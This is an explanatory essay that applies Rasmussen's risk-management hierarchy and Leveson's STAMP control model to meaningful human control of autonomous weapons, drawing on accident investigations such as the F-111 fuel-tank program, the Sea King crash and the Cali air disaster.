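# Sociotechnical models of control applied to autonomous weapons

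## Why control of a weapon can be looked for in an organization

A sociotechnical model of control describes how people, organizations, rules and machines together keep a dangerous process within limits. Together they form a sociotechnical system, such as an airline with its aircraft and regulators, or a town's water supply. Two well-known models of this kind come from safety science. Jens Rasmussen presented risk management as a hierarchy that runs from government down to the work itself, and Nancy Leveson's model, STAMP, attributes accidents to a failure to enforce limits on behaviour. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson (2004) cites the systems theorist Ralph Miles's remark that over every technical system is a social system, which supplies its purpose, goals and decision criteria. Weapons that select their own targets also have a social system over them, so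 people can look for human control of those weapons in that system.

### The weapon and the demand

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The US Department of Defense defines the term similarly in its directive 3000.09, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch use close variants. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) point out in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the British Ministry of Defence used a stricter definition, which reserved "autonomous" for systems that can understand "higher level intent and direction". They knew of no existing or foreseeable weapon that would meet this definition, so anyone who adopts it can put off the whole discussion of autonomous weapons.

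The American definition, by contrast, is too broad. It covers Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, air-defence systems to which nobody has objected in international forums. It also covers Israel's Harpy NG, which can circle an area for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars to destroy, and arguably landmines. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore treat meeting the definition as necessary, but not sufficient, for the kind of autonomy that raises moral questions. The breadth is useful for studying control because armies already operate such weapons, so there is experience to examine.

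The user of an autonomous weapon knows much less at the moment of activation than the user of a rifle does. The core problem, according to Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is that something in the environment sets off the attack, so the user does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when, or where. A crew that launches a Harpy knows the area and the kind of emitter it will attack, but not which radar it will find or who will be standing beside that radar eight hours later.

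Meaningful human control is the demand that humans keep more than nominal control over the use of force. The British organization Article 36 brought the phrase into use in 2013. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, lists its three original elements in an essay for the Modern War Institute. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. Second, a human operator must start the attack with a positive act. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

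There is little agreement beyond the phrase itself. The US directive refers instead to appropriate human judgment. Other texts use "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the two expressions as alternatives and gives more weight to the content than to the choice of term. Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute part of the phrase's success to its vagueness, which lets governments with very different positions keep talking.

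States discuss autonomous weapons mostly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a future instrument, including a requirement of control and human judgement. The group's chair presented the elements the following week, in a session recorded in a machine transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). The Russian delegate replied that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves. In November the review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The states have therefore agreed that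 there must be control, but still disagree about what counts as control.

### Fifteen seconds

Trabucco opens her essay with a hypothetical drone strike. In a remote area, an armed drone detects what it classifies as enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It alerts its operators and requests permission to fire. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone fires, killing six noncombatants.

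The public then argues about whether the operator had meaningful human control. This focus is understandable, since the operator was the last person who might have stopped the strike, and Article 36's demand for a positive act draws attention to the same moment (although its demand for information covers the planners as well). Accident investigators have a similar habit. Leveson observed that when they set out to assign blame, they often trace events backwards only until they reach someone suitable. Most of the reports she had studied on aerospace accidents involving software ended that way, usually with the operators.

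Leveson's example is the American Airlines Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot wanted a radio beacon called Rozo and typed R into the flight computer, which matched R to a different beacon and turned the aircraft toward the mountains. One explanation is pilot error, and another is that the approach chart gave R as the identifier for Rozo while the computer required all four letters. The computer also did not warn the pilot that the beacon at the top of its list was not the nearest one. The airline had not told its crews about duplicate identifiers, and no worldwide standard covered the databases. Leveson lists seven such explanations, each of which is logically sufficient to account for the crash. An investigator's choice among them may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.

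The same exercise shows how many people shaped the drone strike. The drone could fire without an answer from the operator because someone wrote software that allowed it to and someone else accepted that software. A campaign planner had authorized strikes in remote areas, based on an understanding of "remote" that would hold for another fifteen seconds. In a real force, testers would have tried the weapon beforehand, either near houses or only on an empty range, and lawyers would have reviewed it against some description of how commanders meant to use it. A commander would have decided how many drones one operator had to watch. The display's designers also had influence, since Trabucco notes that an operator may react differently to a 95 percent probability that the target is hostile than to a one-in-twenty chance that it is not. By the time the alert came up, these people had fixed most of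 what the weapon could do, and the operator had fifteen seconds to control the rest.

Practical proposals for control support this view. Boulanin and colleagues recommend limits on the weapon's targets, area and time of operation, measures to keep civilians away from it, and an interface through which a user can supervise and intervene. Designers, planners and commanders must do most of this work in advance, and only the supervision has to be left to the operator. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists testing in realistic and variable environments among the requirements for meaningful human control.

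Even in principle, inspecting one part of a weapon system cannot establish that the weapon is safe, because safety also depends on its users and surroundings. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2016) compares firing a gun in a desert, with no person or animal for hundreds of miles, with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but it is safe only in the desert. The people who decide where a weapon is used, and by whom, are often far from where it is fired.

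If human control can be found in the earlier stages of a weapon's life, a government could field a weapon that nobody can stop and claim that the work of its designers, reviewers and planners adds up to human control. Trabucco does not claim that the stages add up in this way, and she leaves the threshold for human control open. Without a test that separates people who control a process from people who merely took part in it, almost any weapon would count as being under human control on this wider view.

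### What it takes to control something

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with regulating machines and processes, has such a test. A thermostat is the simplest example. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the thermostat compares the reading with the temperature someone has set. If the room is colder, the thermostat switches on the heater. When the sensor shows that the room has reached the set temperature, the thermostat switches the heater off. This is a feedback loop, in which the measured result of one action determines the next. A heater on a timer has no feedback loop, so it runs just as long on a hot day as on a cold one.

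An air-defence crew also works in a loop. Radar picks up an object, and a screen displays its track with a label such as "friendly" or "hostile". The crew decides what the object is, fires or holds fire, and watches the screen to see what happens to it. An enemy may deliberately disturb this loop by trying to make the readings wrong.

Leveson gives four conditions that anyone or anything must meet in order to control a process:

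- A goal. The thermostat has its set temperature. The crew has to stop incoming missiles and must also spare friendly and civilian aircraft.
- A means of acting. The thermostat can switch the heater. The crew can fire, hold fire or change the settings of the system.
- A way of observing the state of the process. For the thermostat this is the sensor; for the crew it is radar, radio and reports from other units.
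- A model of the process. The thermostat needs only the current temperature, the set temperature and perhaps a rule or two about what heating does. The crew needs a picture of what is in the sky and of what its own weapon will do next.

Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), who write about safety management with nuclear power in mind, arrive at nearly the same list as Leveson: a system model, observability, controllability and a "preference function", meaning a goal.

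People can meet the other conditions and still fail because their model is wrong. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* had full power to keep the ship at its mooring, but he wrongly believed that its doors were closed and ordered it to sail.

Now suppose that missiles arrive faster than the crew can decide, and the crew switches the system to automatic fire. Leveson notes that organizations commonly delegate decisions to a level that gets its information sooner. Here that level is the software, which now closes the loop between radar and missile. The crew's own loop now has to control the software, so the crew needs to see how the software has classified each object and know under what conditions the software will launch. If the display does not provide this information, the crew no longer controls the weapon in the engineer's sense, even with a working abort button.

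Similar control loops operate above the crew, but more slowly. A commander acts through orders and rules of engagement and observes through reports; a procurement office acts through contracts and observes through test results. Their models of what they control can be less detailed than the crew's. Leveson gives the example of an oil refinery manager, who needs to know the state of the safety equipment and of the workforce's training. Control at these levels does not require rigid command, since a superior may set an objective and let subordinates choose the method, provided the results are reported back.

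By this test, Trabucco's operator had some goal, an alert to look at, and a way to say no. Trabucco does not say whether the operator had a sound model of the weapon. An operator who believed that the drone would hold fire until it got an answer would have had good reason to keep deliberating, and it would have been up to trainers and interface designers to prevent that mistaken belief.

### Many hands

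Finding out who controlled a weapon does not settle who should answer for what it did. Causal contribution, accountability and moral responsibility are often confused here. A person contributes causally to a strike if their action or inaction helped to bring it about. A person is accountable if they must explain their conduct to a body that can judge it, such as a court or a parliamentary committee. A person is morally responsible for an act, an omission or an outcome if it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. A minister may be accountable for a strike without having known about it. An engineer who hid a defect may deserve blame even if no committee ever examines what the engineer did.

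The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. He rejected the two usual remedies, placing responsibility on the hierarchy or spreading it over the collective, and proposed looking at what each person caused and willed.

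That inquiry has to deal with excuses. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, holds individuals responsible for an outcome to the extent that their acts or omissions caused it and did not come from compulsion or ignorance. Large organizations leave many people ignorant or powerless. Thompson writes that the people who knew of a defect in the structure may have lacked the power to repair it, and those who had the power may not have known of it, though often they should have. A control engineer would recognize this separation between observing a problem and being able to act on it. Leveson describes a spaceflight case in which a typing error on a data tape led to the loss of a Titan/Centaur launcher and its Milstar satellite. Each of the developers thought someone else was testing the software with the actual tape, but nobody was.

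Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that the phrase "many hands" can cover. In a responsibility void, none of the individuals involved is responsible for the outcome. Where responsibility is fragmented, at least some of them are responsible, but for different features of the outcome. The strike Trabucco describes could be either. Perhaps the programmer is responsible for the rule that let the drone fire without permission and the planner for the choice of area, but nobody seems responsible for the six deaths.

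Trabucco would leave accountability out of the definition of control because, she argues, it matters only after an attack and does not affect how the system behaves. This seems to overlook incentives. Thompson defends holding individuals responsible partly because people who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to take more care over it. The decisions at issue here include those that programmers and planners make long before any attack. Leveson, by contrast, wants investigators to ask how the whole system contributed to a loss, and calls blame "the enemy of safety". A good safety analysis may therefore identify every gap in an organization without identifying anyone to blame.

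That leaves two questions about any autonomous weapon. The first is which limits on its behaviour lack a controller, meaning that nobody has the duty, the means and the information together to enforce them. The second is who is accountable for the missing controller.

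## Rasmussen's hierarchy of risk management

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how Rasmussen's research group at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous industrial plants. Accident records showed that operators had trouble with the equipment, so the group took up psychology and display design. It then studied the planners who prepare the operators' work, the managers above the planners, and finally the laws by which governments try to influence managers. Combining the findings from each level did not explain how a whole society controls a hazard, partly because people often adapted to local safety improvements in ways nobody had predicted. Rasmussen therefore proposed treating all the levels as one control structure.

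### From the law down to the work

Rasmussen's diagram has six levels: government, regulators and industry associations, the company, its management, its staff, and the work, including the hazardous process. Laws, regulations, company policies, plans and actions pass down through the levels, and each level has to add detail that the level above could not know. Legislators decide how to weigh safety against employment and trade. Regulators turn that decision into rules for each kind of workplace, and a company then has to fit the rules to its own equipment. Work logs, incident reports, safety reviews and public opinion pass back up.

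Of the levels in the hierarchy, technology changes fastest, management more slowly and legislation slowest. Regulators in the United States typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules, and technology kept changing in the meantime. This delay helped lead to a "general duty" clause, which requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognized hazards by whatever means they choose. Rasmussen regarded such clauses as feedback control, in which people who know the workplace write the detailed rules and the authorities have to find out whether the rules work. He wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Meaningful human control resembles a general duty because it sets a goal for armed forces and leaves much of the method to them. A government that adopts it therefore needs good information about what its forces do.

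Rasmussen would ask about the objectives, information, competence and commitment of each controller in the structure. The first three roughly match Leveson's conditions for controlling a process. Commitment is a useful addition because a manager may know about a hazard and have the money to deal with it, but spend the money on something else.

### When the levels lose touch

Researchers had mostly studied one level at a time, comparing managers with managers across many industries. Rasmussen wanted studies of the "vertical interaction" between the levels that control one particular hazard. Later writers usually speak of vertical integration, meaning that decisions at the top reach the work and information about the work reaches the top. When this connection fails, people at every level can do their jobs competently by their own standards even though the hazard is no longer controlled.

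*Chemical Exposure of Air Force Maintenance Workers* (2001), the report of a Royal Australian Air Force board of inquiry, documents such a failure inside a military hierarchy. For more than twenty years, maintenance workers crawled into the fuel tanks of F-111 aircraft to reseal leaking seams. The board estimated that toxic chemicals had done long-term damage to the health of more than 400 people. The procedure for the last repair program, which began in 1996, required two supply hoses and two exhaust vents to ventilate the tank while workers sprayed sealant inside. The workers found this impractical and sprayed without the ventilation for more than a year, and no senior commander ever learned of it.

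Reports of the symptoms did get part of the way up the chain of command. A squadron leader heard about them and asked the base medical centre to investigate. The medical staff ran tests, most of which could not have identified chemical exposure, and replied that the protective measures were adequate. The squadron leader apparently took no further action and did not tell the wing commander, although the two met daily. About a year later, the wing commander learned of the symptoms and suspended the program. One former commander of the maintenance wing told the board he was confident that any serious safety concern would have come up the chain quickly, so when he sent orders down and heard nothing alarming back, he concluded that all was well.

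The board did not think the officers were unusually careless. The engineer who took charge of the aircraft maintenance section in July 1999 was three years out of engineering school and had 170 people in seven sections under him. He watched part of one spraying job, did not understand the process well enough to judge it, and assumed the workers were following the approved procedure. Senior officers thought it wrong to "micro-manage" their subordinates, which in practice left the subordinates to decide which results to report.

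### How work drifts towards an accident

Broken communication does not explain why practice moves in a dangerous direction in the first place. Rasmussen begins his explanation by observing that workers almost never follow rules to the letter. The writer of an instruction usually has one task in mind, while the worker has several going at once. Civil servants can even go on strike by working according to the rules. After an accident, investigators can therefore always find someone who broke a rule by following established practice.

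The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, whose captain sailed in the belief that the doors were closed, capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Rasmussen traced the accident to decisions in several places:

- A shipyard had added equipment to the ship, truck companies routinely sent excess loads, and the people handling passengers let too many aboard. All of this reduced the ship's stability.
- The company's operations managers transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and the crew had to change their docking procedure.
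- Time pressure, standing orders and the crew's working patterns encouraged unsafe shortcuts.

Each of these people was trying to do a local job cheaply and well. None of them could easily see how many of the ship's other protections others had already compromised.

Rasmussen generalized this into a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first the company fails economically, beyond the second the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Within these boundaries people have many ways to get a job done, and they vary their methods from day to day, a little like the random movements of molecules in a gas. Two pressures give this variation a direction. Managers push for efficiency, which moves the work away from economic failure, and workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Together these pressures move the work towards the safety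 boundary, even if nobody decides to take a risk.

The first two boundaries are also much easier to notice than the safety boundary. A manager sees the accounts and a worker feels tired, but a well-protected system gives little sign that it has become less safe. Engineers often build several independent defences against the same accident, so a shortcut that weakens one of them has no immediate effect, and the person who takes it learns that it works. How safe the shortcut is depends on whether people elsewhere have neglected the other defences, which that person has no way of knowing.

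In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson describe a US Air Force system with a relief valve and a backup valve. An operator commanded the relief valve to open, and its indicator lights came on, but the lights showed only that power had reached the valve, not whether it had opened. The valve had stayed shut, the operator saw no reason to use the backup, and the system exploded. The engineers had believed they did not need to examine the wiring because they trusted the backup.

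Oversight can decay in the same way. Marais and Leveson describe a loop in which strict inspection and training lower the accident rate, and people then come to see the inspection as costly and unnecessary and cut it back. Accidents do not increase at once, so the cut seems harmless, and when they do increase, the connection is hard to see. NASA built a strong safety program after the Apollo launch-pad fire of 1967, but the commission that investigated the 1986 *Challenger* accident found a "silent safety program" at an agency that had come to regard shuttle flights as routine. Marais and Leveson recommend setting the level of oversight by the long-term trend in risk, since a low accident rate may only reflect the oversight of several years ago.

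Rasmussen also argued that if someone had prevented the particular act that set off an accident, another act would very likely have set it off later. He cited the court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, which he read as showing a gradual migration towards disaster under competitive pressure. This conclusion is harder to accept as it stands, because he drew it from cases in which the disaster happened. Plenty of companies must have drifted for years and then recovered without appearing in court reports. Rasmussen conceded that finding the boundary of safe operation in loosely structured kinds of work was still a research problem, so drift is easier to recognize afterwards than to measure while it is happening.

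Rasmussen's practical advice holds despite this objection. A wider safety margin may not last, because people tend to use it up, as drivers did with anti-lock brakes. Safety campaigns help only as long as they continue. He thought it more promising to make the boundary visible to the people working near it and to let them practise recovering when they get too close.

### Drawing the map of an accident

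Rasmussen and Inge Svedung turned the hierarchy into a diagram, the AcciMap, which places each cause of an accident on the level where it arose. Rasmussen's example is a tanker truck that went into a roadside ditch and spilled oil into a drinking-water supply. A guide from the oil and gas industry, HPOG's *The AcciMap approach*, gives a procedure that an analyst could apply to that spill:

1. Review the evidence from the investigation.
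2. Enter the immediate physical events and human actions on the lowest levels. The road was narrow and snowy, the truck was going too fast, and its tank ruptured.
3. Take each of these in turn, look for contributing factors on the higher levels, and connect them with lines. The speed may lead up to a delivery schedule, then to company policy, then to competition between hauliers. The state of the road leads to a maintenance budget.
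4. Test every line by asking whether the lower event would probably have been avoided without the higher one, and whether some intermediate step is missing.
5. Fill the gaps, merge duplicates, and follow each chain at least as far as the organization.
6. For each factor that someone could change, write a recommendation and name the party who should carry it out.

Above the lowest levels, the guide tells analysts to leave out individuals' names and write "inadequate pilot training", for example, instead of naming the poorly trained pilot. This keeps attention on conditions that would affect anyone in the job.

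*Assessing Organisational Factors in Aircraft Accidents*, by Debrincat, Bil and Clark, contains an AcciMap of the April 2005 crash of an Australian Navy Sea King helicopter on the Indonesian island of Nias. The helicopter was on an earthquake relief mission, and the crash killed nine people and seriously injured two. A bolt had slipped out of a linkage in the flight controls because the split pin that should have secured it was missing or ineffective. Maintenance staff had left work on the linkage incomplete about two months earlier.

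The map places this physical sequence at the bottom, organizational deficiencies in the middle, and the influence of government and society at the top. Debrincat and colleagues traced the missing pin to an error around a shift changeover and to inadequate supervision, then asked why the supervision was inadequate. They also analysed the accident as a series of failed defences, using a model by the psychologist James Reason. They report that pressure to keep more helicopters available, combined with a serious lack of resources, had forced maintenance away from the standard procedures. The Navy had promoted officers quickly to fill gaps, and some lacked the training or experience for their posts. Engineers' warnings largely went unheeded. According to Kerr, in *Sea King BoI report released*, the board of inquiry described the result as an "embedded culture of shortcuts and workarounds".

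This is close to the drift that Rasmussen described in companies, but the map does not confirm his theory independently. Debrincat and colleagues built it from one source, the board's report, and acknowledged that their choice of boxes was partly subjective. The AcciMap was broader than Reason's series of defences because it can follow several causal chains at once instead of one. Debrincat and colleagues also suggested mapping the maintenance faults that staff had caught in time, so that a squadron could learn from its own drift before a crash.

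### The levels above a weapon

Rasmussen's hierarchy can be translated to an autonomous weapon roughly as follows.

| Rasmussen's level | Counterpart | Control actions | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Legislature | Laws, budgets | Ministers' reports, public inquiries |
| Regulators and associations | Ministry | Weapons policy, approval for use | Test results, incident reports |
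| Company | Procurement and test bodies | Specifications, contracts, technical limits | Trial data, defects found in service |
| Management | Command | Rules of engagement, area, duration, crew size | Mission reports, near misses |
| Staff | Crew | Settings, activation, abort | Display, alarms, other units' reports |
| Work | Weapon | Selection and attack of targets | Sensor readings |

Rasmussen's hierarchy fits autonomous weapons only loosely at its middle levels. A test body does not normally give orders to a commander. It influences operations mainly by deciding what a weapon can do and telling the commander its limits. The manufacturer belongs somewhere beside the procurement office. Rasmussen put a physical process, such as a chemical reaction or a moving ship, at the bottom of the hierarchy, but the software in an autonomous weapon is itself a controller and makes choices that a crew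 would otherwise make.

A deeper difference is that Rasmussen wrote about preventing accidental side effects of productive work, whereas a weapon is supposed to cause harm, so harm alone is not a failure. A weapon's third boundary therefore has to separate permitted attacks from attacks on civilians, friendly forces or anyone else who should have been spared. This boundary moves when people move, even if the crew and the weapon do nothing differently.

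Rasmussen distinguished hazards according to how people can learn to control them. Factory injuries are frequent enough to study statistically. Aircraft and ferry designers learn largely from the latest major accident, and nuclear engineers have to predict accidents because waiting to learn from one would be too dangerous. None of these approaches suits autonomous weapons well. Serious failures are probably too few and too varied for statistics, and the last failure can be a poor guide to the next if the enemy changes tactics. *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) argued that industry could no longer base risk management on responses to past accidents, because hazards and their control requirements changed too often. Prediction works best where a stable structure, such as a reactor building, confines the course of an accident. Where the course depends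 on circumstances, Rasmussen held that protection has to come from preventing the release of the hazard. For a weapon in open country, that means putting most of the effort into deciding when, where and with what settings to activate it.

### What pushes an armed force

Applying the drift model to an army requires identifying a pressure that affects it as competition affects a company, because financial losses do not bankrupt an army. Rasmussen did not extend the model to armies himself.

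In peacetime the substitute may be quite similar to the original. The Royal Australian Air Force board compared maintenance squadrons to private producers whose customers, the flying squadrons, wanted serviceable aircraft. The flying squadrons' needs came first in almost everything, including the order in which the medical service treated people. In 1979 and 1980 one worker's job was to burn a toxic chemical in a remote corner of the base. He complained of memory loss and vertigo. Nobody changed his working conditions, but he had orders never to run the incinerator while an F-111 was taking off, in case the fumes damaged the aircraft.

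In war, tempo and threat are the obvious candidates. In a study of friendly fire, Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) wrote that the complexity and high tempo of modern warfare can lead to confusion on the battlefield. By their count, accidents and friendly fire accounted for 23 of the 33 British deaths and 49 of the 139 American deaths during the warfighting in Iraq between 21 March and 30 April 2003. These figures show how much harm a force can do to itself in a fast campaign, but they do not separate the effect of tempo from that of poor equipment, bad weather or inexperience. Threat affects a crew more directly. If they hold fire and the object on the screen is a missile, people on their own side may die within a minute, whereas the harm from an unnecessary shot may fall on strangers and come to light much later, if at all.

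A shortage of crews corresponds to Rasmussen's boundary of unacceptable workload. Suppose a crew supervises two armed drones and checks every target against a second source. The commander, short of people, assigns the crew four drones, then six. The crew begins to skip the second check when the software reports high confidence. Nothing goes wrong, because planners have so far sent the drones only to empty areas. The planners, who believe the crew still checks every target, start to include areas near villages. Each of these adjustments is reasonable, but together they result in drones attacking near villages based only on the software's assessment.

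Research on aircraft carriers suggests that this outcome is avoidable. A Berkeley group whose work Rasmussen summarizes sailed on long missions and found that crews reorganized themselves when the tempo rose. Formal rank mattered less, and people's functions overlapped heavily, which protected against errors. A high tempo therefore need not reduce safety if there are enough people to watch one another's work. An armed force that buys autonomous weapons to save on crew may be removing that overlap.

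The same researchers were surprised to find that the rapid turnover of naval staff encouraged learning. The Australian board took nearly the opposite view of the Air Force's practice of moving people to new jobs every two or three years, because new supervisors could not understand the technical work well enough to question it. Newcomers may help when they work beside experienced colleagues, as on a carrier's deck, but may do harm when they arrive alone to supervise a process they have never seen. An officer who takes over a unit with an unfamiliar autonomous weapon would be in the second situation.

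The board also recalled how the Australian Navy once dealt with crew shortages. Under its policy of "ship stoppers", a ship could not sail without certain critical crew, such as radio operators, and the captain had no discretion to make an exception. A comparable rule for an autonomous weapon could forbid automatic fire unless a crew of a fixed size, trained on the current version of the software, was on duty. This would give the commander a visible boundary of the kind Rasmussen wanted, but the weapon would stay switched off on some days.

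### Regulators inside the force

The regulatory level of Rasmussen's hierarchy applies least well to autonomous weapons. In his diagram, regulators stand outside the company and can compel it to act. He recognized that their independence could weaken even while they remained formally outside the company. From his analysis of tanker and ferry accidents, he concluded that competition in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s had neutralized insurers and national administrations as checks on safety, and that shipowners had influenced the classification societies, which certify ships. Owners and classification societies had also failed to keep legislators adequately informed.

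An armed force often lacks even the formal separation. The Navy that flew the Sea King had no legal obligation to comply with civil aviation safety standards, as Debrincat and colleagues note. After the crash, the defence department's own team investigated. Civil investigators analysed the cockpit audio at that team's request, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *RAN Sea King Accident N16-100 'Shark 02', Nias Island, Indonesia*. The Defence Flight Safety Bureau, which investigated a later helicopter crash, is also part of the defence organization, though it describes itself in *6th Aviation Regiment NHIndustries MRH-90 Taipan A40-040 Spatial Disorientation leading to CFIT* as the Australian force's "independent" accident investigator.

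The force's investigations of itself were frank. The Sea King board wrote 1,700 pages and about 250 recommendations, and the F-111 board declared that if anybody was to be held accountable, it was the Air Force. But in both cases people inside the force had known enough to act much earlier. A report before the Sea King crash had warned that the squadron lacked staff and was heading for an accident. In 1981 an inquiry into sick Air Force spray painters had made recommendations that would have reduced the F-111 workers' exposure, but nobody applied them to the F-111 program. In these two cases, at least, the force could find its own faults but had nobody who could make it correct them in time, which is where an outside regulator would have mattered most. Marais and Leveson recommend tying safety goals to standards that outsiders set and enforce, because organizations under pressure tend to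 lower their own goals and may even regard the change as an improvement.

The F-111 report itself contains a good counterexample. The board considered the Air Force's management of flying safety a model for other organizations, with central control of airworthiness, clear lines of responsibility and a system for reporting incidents before they became accidents. The Air Force ran all of this itself. Its management of flying safety had improved after fourteen military aircraft crashes in two years, which killed 23 people and led to a critical television documentary. The board warned that safety on the ground would not easily attract the same attention, because its failures were less visible.

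Deaths caused by an autonomous weapon could be even less visible. An air force has its own reasons to prevent crashes because it loses pilots and aircraft in them, but it loses neither when it mistakenly strikes strangers in a remote area. Friendly fire is more like a crash because the force loses its own people. When American fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq in 1994, they killed Americans and allies, and investigators spent two years on the case. The deaths of civilians in a remote area may get no such investigation, and without one, people at the levels above the weapon would have little reason to think anything needed correcting.

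## Leveson's STAMP and the ways a controller can be missing

Rasmussen showed that people at every level of an organization can do their jobs competently while the organization loses control of a hazard. Leveson pointed out that machines can also work as specified while control is lost, and gave the example of a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave its controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day a sensor signalled that a gearbox was low on oil, and the computer did as specified. It had just added catalyst and had only started to increase the cooling water, so the water kept flowing at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

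The computer, the valves and the alarm all worked. A more reliable computer would also have frozen the controls, so the usual remedy of better parts would not have prevented the accident.

### What is wrong with a chain of failures

Engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events, mostly component failures and human errors. They try to break the chain by making components more durable or adding backups, so that an accident requires several failures at once. Leveson accepted that this approach works for fairly simple systems and for physical parts that wear out. She intended her model, STAMP, for accidents that the approach explains badly.

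A chain of events has no natural beginning, so investigators can stop at the operator, and often do. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, a maintenance worker washed a pipe without first inserting a safety disk, and the resulting leak led to the worst industrial accident in history. Starting the chain with the worker leaves out that the company had already shut off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce, and that a similar leak had occurred a year earlier with less serious results.

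Treating accidents as chains of events also makes backups look more useful than they are. NASA once flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, so that one could cover for errors in the other. Every software problem found in the flight tests came from the program added to manage the two versions, which was much more complex than the control software itself.

Software fits badly into accident models based on a chain of failures. Engineers' diagrams of possible accidents often contain a box labelled "Software Fails". Leveson considered this box useless and misleading, because most software-related accidents happen while the software is doing what its engineers intended. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, describes how NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander this way. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs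 during descent, the movement produced brief false signals in the landing sensors, which was normal. The software treated the signals as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air.

Like the gun in the crowded mall, a weapon can be reliable without being safe. Leveson and her colleagues define reliability as the probability that a component will behave as specified, over a given time and under given conditions, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. A weapon could always recognize targets exactly as its specification requires and still be unsafe because the specification overlooks ambulances.

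### Constraints

The basic concept in STAMP is the safety constraint, a limit on behaviour that must hold to avoid a given loss. At the reactor, water had to be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst was flowing into the reactor. Engineers could have turned this into an instruction to always open the water valve before the catalyst valve, but the programmers had only the general rule about freezing the controls. In STAMP, the accident happened because nobody enforced the constraint on the water.

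Constraints help with a problem that Rasmussen's model left open, which is that a weapon is supposed to do harm. Leveson and colleagues note that a chemical company's mission is to make chemicals, and that not poisoning the neighbours is a constraint on how it does so. Similarly, a weapon's mission is to destroy certain targets, and sparing everyone else is a constraint on that mission. One of their own examples of a constraint is that pilots in a combat zone must be able to tell hostile targets from friendly ones.

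A passive control enforces a constraint by its presence, with no further action needed. *Engineering a Safer World* describes a high-power outlet behind a door, with the circuit running through the door so that opening it cuts the power. An active control would need a sensor to detect the open door and a device to order the power off, and both would have to work before someone touched the outlet. For a drone, a passive control might be a fuel tank too small for it to reach the nearest town. An active control might be software that compares the drone's position with a map and turns it back, which depends on a correct position and an up-to-date map.

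Engineers often have good reasons to choose active controls, such as flexibility or lower weight. But software is free of the limits that physical materials place on a machine's complexity, so it is quite easy to write a program whose behaviour nobody can predict under all conditions. Leveson calls this the "curse of flexibility".

### The control structure

The control structure shows who or what must enforce each constraint. Leveson draws two hierarchies side by side, one for developing a system and one for operating it, each with levels much like Rasmussen's.

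The public water supply in Ontario, Canada, shows how such a structure divides the work. The two constraints are that the water must stay clean and that, if it does not, public health measures must limit people's exposure. The province sets up and funds regulators and checks that they are doing their job. The local utility adds chlorine and measures how much remains in the water, which gives a quick indication of contamination. Laboratory samples are more accurate but take longer. Leveson does not require every such structure to include a government regulator, as long as responsibility for safety is suitably distributed.

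The two hierarchies also have to exchange information. Any safety analysis rests on assumptions about where and how people will use the product, so the manufacturer has to tell users these assumptions, and users have to report how the product behaves. The designers of early implanted pacemakers assumed patients would be adults who lay quietly in the doctor's office during programming. Doctors later began implanting them in children, and the analysis no longer held. Similarly, a manufacturer that has tested target recognition only in a desert needs to tell commanders so, and a commander who wants to use the weapon in a town needs some way to have it tested there first.

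### Process models

Every controller needs a model of the process it controls, which Leveson calls its process model. This model must include the relationships that should hold, the current state, and the ways the state can change. A person who supervises automation also needs a model of the automation.

Accidents often follow when a controller's model doesn't match reality. Leveson lists real examples: software raised an aircraft's landing gear while the aircraft was on the ground, and a controller failed to identify an object as friendly and fired a missile at it. A model may be wrong from the start, or become wrong because feedback is missing, late or misread. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, one computer sent an error message that another read as data about the rocket's orientation and used to steer.

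A controller with a wrong model can make four kinds of mistake. It may fail to take a necessary action, as when an air-defence crew does not abort an attack on an airliner. It may take an unsafe action, such as firing at a friendly aircraft. It may act too early or too late, for example by aborting after the missile has hit. It may also stop an action too soon or continue it too long, for example by leaving the system on automatic after the raid is over.

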